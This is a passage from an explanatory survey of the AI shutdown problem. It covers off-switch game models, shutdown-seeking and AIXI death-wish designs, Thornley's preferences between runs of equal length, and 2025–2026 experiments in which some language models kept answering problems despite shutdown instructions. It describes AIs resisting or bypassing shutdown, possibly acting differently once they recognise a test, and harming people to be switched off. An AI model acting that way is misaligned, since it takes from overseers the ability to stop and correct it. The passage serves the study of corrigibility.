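In general, let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good and *e* the person's error rate. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so the robot waits only if *p* is between *e* and 1 − *e*. Below *e*, it switches itself off. If the error rate is 10 percent, the robot ignores the person once it is more than 90 percent sure the action is good. It defers only while the person is more reliable than its own best guess. A superintelligence would usually expect its own judgment to be better, and in this model it would then have no reason to leave the switch working.

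Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference can be a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They also modeled a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the action is worth *U*, the person allows it with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>),

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how erratic the person is. With β at 5, the person allows an action worth 10 about 88 percent of the time and an action worth 1 about 55 percent of the time. The robot's incentive to wait again grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes more erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to every possible pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

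Designers can't preserve the switch simply by making the robot very unsure of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, more so when it has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

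The agent also has to be uncertain about the goal itself, not only about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent would try to learn whether stimulants or opiates work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should maximize their satisfaction.

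### When the AI has private information

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, an AI helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

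| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or modern. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The four outcomes are then worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, or 1.75 on average. So even an AI that shares the exact goals of a perfectly rational person does best by bypassing the off switch half the time.

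Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. They also show that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. The person's missing information is a worse problem for human control than human error, because careful training can make people more reliable but can't give them all of a superintelligence's private information.

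In the off-switch game, the agent's incentive to leave its off switch working depends entirely on its goal. A robot whose goal was to make paperclips, rather than to do what is good for the person, would gain nothing from the person's advice about what is good.

### Agents that prefer to stop

Another approach is to make the agent want to be switched off. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI's attitude to its own death depends on the scale of its rewards. AIXI's models of the world are programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to all its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the probability that the agent will die, meaning that it will never observe or act again.

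Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward-maximizing agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.8 per step by working for ten more steps. It values survival at 8 and death at 0, so it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the same work yields −0.2 per step, or −2 in total, so the agent prefers death. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it does here because the reward for being dead stays at 0. Martin and colleagues also prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and choose it if they are always negative.

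They suggest that this could serve as a tripwire, because an agent designed this way would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) also treats the design as a tripwire. The label fits because greater ability triggers the shutdown. Unlike Bostrom's version, it needs no test that the agent could evade, and the agent has no motive to sabotage the mechanism.

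However, nobody can set the level at which it triggers. An agent that can reach its own power switch may not be dangerous yet, and one that can't might cause a lot of damage trying. Martin and colleagues admit that an agent with a death wish is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Everitt, Lea and Hutter warn that, under any shutdown method, helper programs created by the agent may keep running after the agent has stopped.

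The result is also less clear for AIXI, which must learn about its environment. An agent that learns can never observe its own death, so surviving makes the world seem safer. For example, suppose one model predicts a 10 percent risk of death at each step and another predicts none. After the agent survives 20 steps, the first model's weight relative to the second has fallen to 12 percent of its initial value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI eventually comes to expect almost no chance of dying on the course it is following, even if the real risk is high. It might then overlook a way to end itself that would have worked.

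In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would prevent the AI from shutting itself down and would shut it down in return for completing its assigned task. Such an AI would have little use for the long-term power that an AI with other goals might seek. If it became dangerously capable, it might reveal this by escaping its restrictions and switching itself off.

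An AI that wants to be shut down might threaten or harm people to make them switch it off, and Soares and colleagues had already warned against rewarding shutdown too highly for this reason. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome the problem. The AI's harmful behavior would at least stop once it was shut down, unlike that of an AI trying to keep power. But that matters little if causing a disaster is the quickest way to get people to shut it down.

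### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to prove why the shutdown problem is hard. His forum essay *The shutdown problem* and his 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies* contain theorems showing that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button. In the article, he also shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more to control the button.

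A short argument conveys the main difficulty. Suppose an agent can be shut down immediately, or run on and make one paperclip, or run on and make two:

1. To be useful, the agent must prefer two paperclips to one.
2. To leave the button alone, it should have no preference between being shut down and either of the other outcomes.
3. If its preferences are complete, having no preference between two outcomes means that it values them equally.
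4. It then values one paperclip the same as shutdown, and shutdown the same as two paperclips, so it must value one paperclip the same as two. This contradicts the first step.

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. He relies on the idea of a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one option improves slightly. For example, someone with no preference between a career in music and one in law may still have none after the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. Such a person doesn't value the two careers equally, because if they did, the raise would make them prefer law. An agent with such gaps can prefer two paperclips to one and still have no preference between getting either amount and being shut down.

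Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose an agent will score 10 points if its operators shut it down early and 20 if they do not, and both are equally likely. It could guarantee the longer run by resisting shutdown, but this would lower its score by 1 point. A reward maximizer compares an expected 15 with a certain 19 and resists. Thornley's agent ignores the change in the chance of an early shutdown. It compares 10 with 9 for short runs and 20 with 19 for long ones, so resisting looks worse in both cases. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is.

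This improves on utility indifference because the agent still takes into account what happens in the runs that end early. The argument relies on the assumption that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. If it had none, the agent would have no preference and might resist by chance.

Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). Simple agents collected coins on small grids and could make a run longer by pressing a button that delayed shutdown. The reward for a run depended on the share the agent collected of the coins available in that time, and it shrank each time the agent repeated a run length. If it shrank by 10 percent each time, four perfect runs would earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 if all were the same length, and 3.8 if two were short and two were long. The trained agents learned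 to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between the lengths largely at random.

The experiment shows that developers can train this pattern into a small agent. It doesn't show that a far more capable agent would keep the pattern in unfamiliar situations, or that choosing lengths at random on a grid leads to accepting shutdown elsewhere. Even a perfect version of this method would depend on the agent having the right preferences, so people would have to solve part of the motivation problem before they could trust the switch.

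### Shutdown resistance in current models

Some current language models resist shutdown in tests. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 models a series of simple problems. Partway through, they told the model that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. They counted a trial as resistance if the model still answered later problems. In more than 100,000 trials, resistance rates varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions, and reached 97 percent even when the instructions told the model not to interfere with the shutdown.

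*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It distinguishes three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene, and that they will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The experiment directly supports the first claim but gives much weaker support to the last, because a model that finishes a set of problems against instructions might not resist when much more is at stake.

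The experiment also does not settle why the models resisted. They had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have prioritized the wrong one. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and resistance fell to zero when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. That suggests confusion more than a drive for self-preservation, at least in those two models. In Schlatter and colleagues' trials, clearer instructions changed how often models resisted but did not stop every model from resisting.

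The distinction matters less than it might seem for someone who depends on a tripwire. The agent in the 100-step example also has no drive for self-preservation, and it disables the switch to finish its task. A model that misjudges which instruction takes priority can defeat a shutdown mechanism just as effectively, although its developers should find this error easier to correct.

A single type of task is also a narrow basis for judging a model. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any trajectory (the record of what an agent did) into a shutdown evaluation, which would allow tests in much more varied situations. A low rate of resistance in such tests would still leave some doubt, since a model might accept the shutdown only because it recognized the test.
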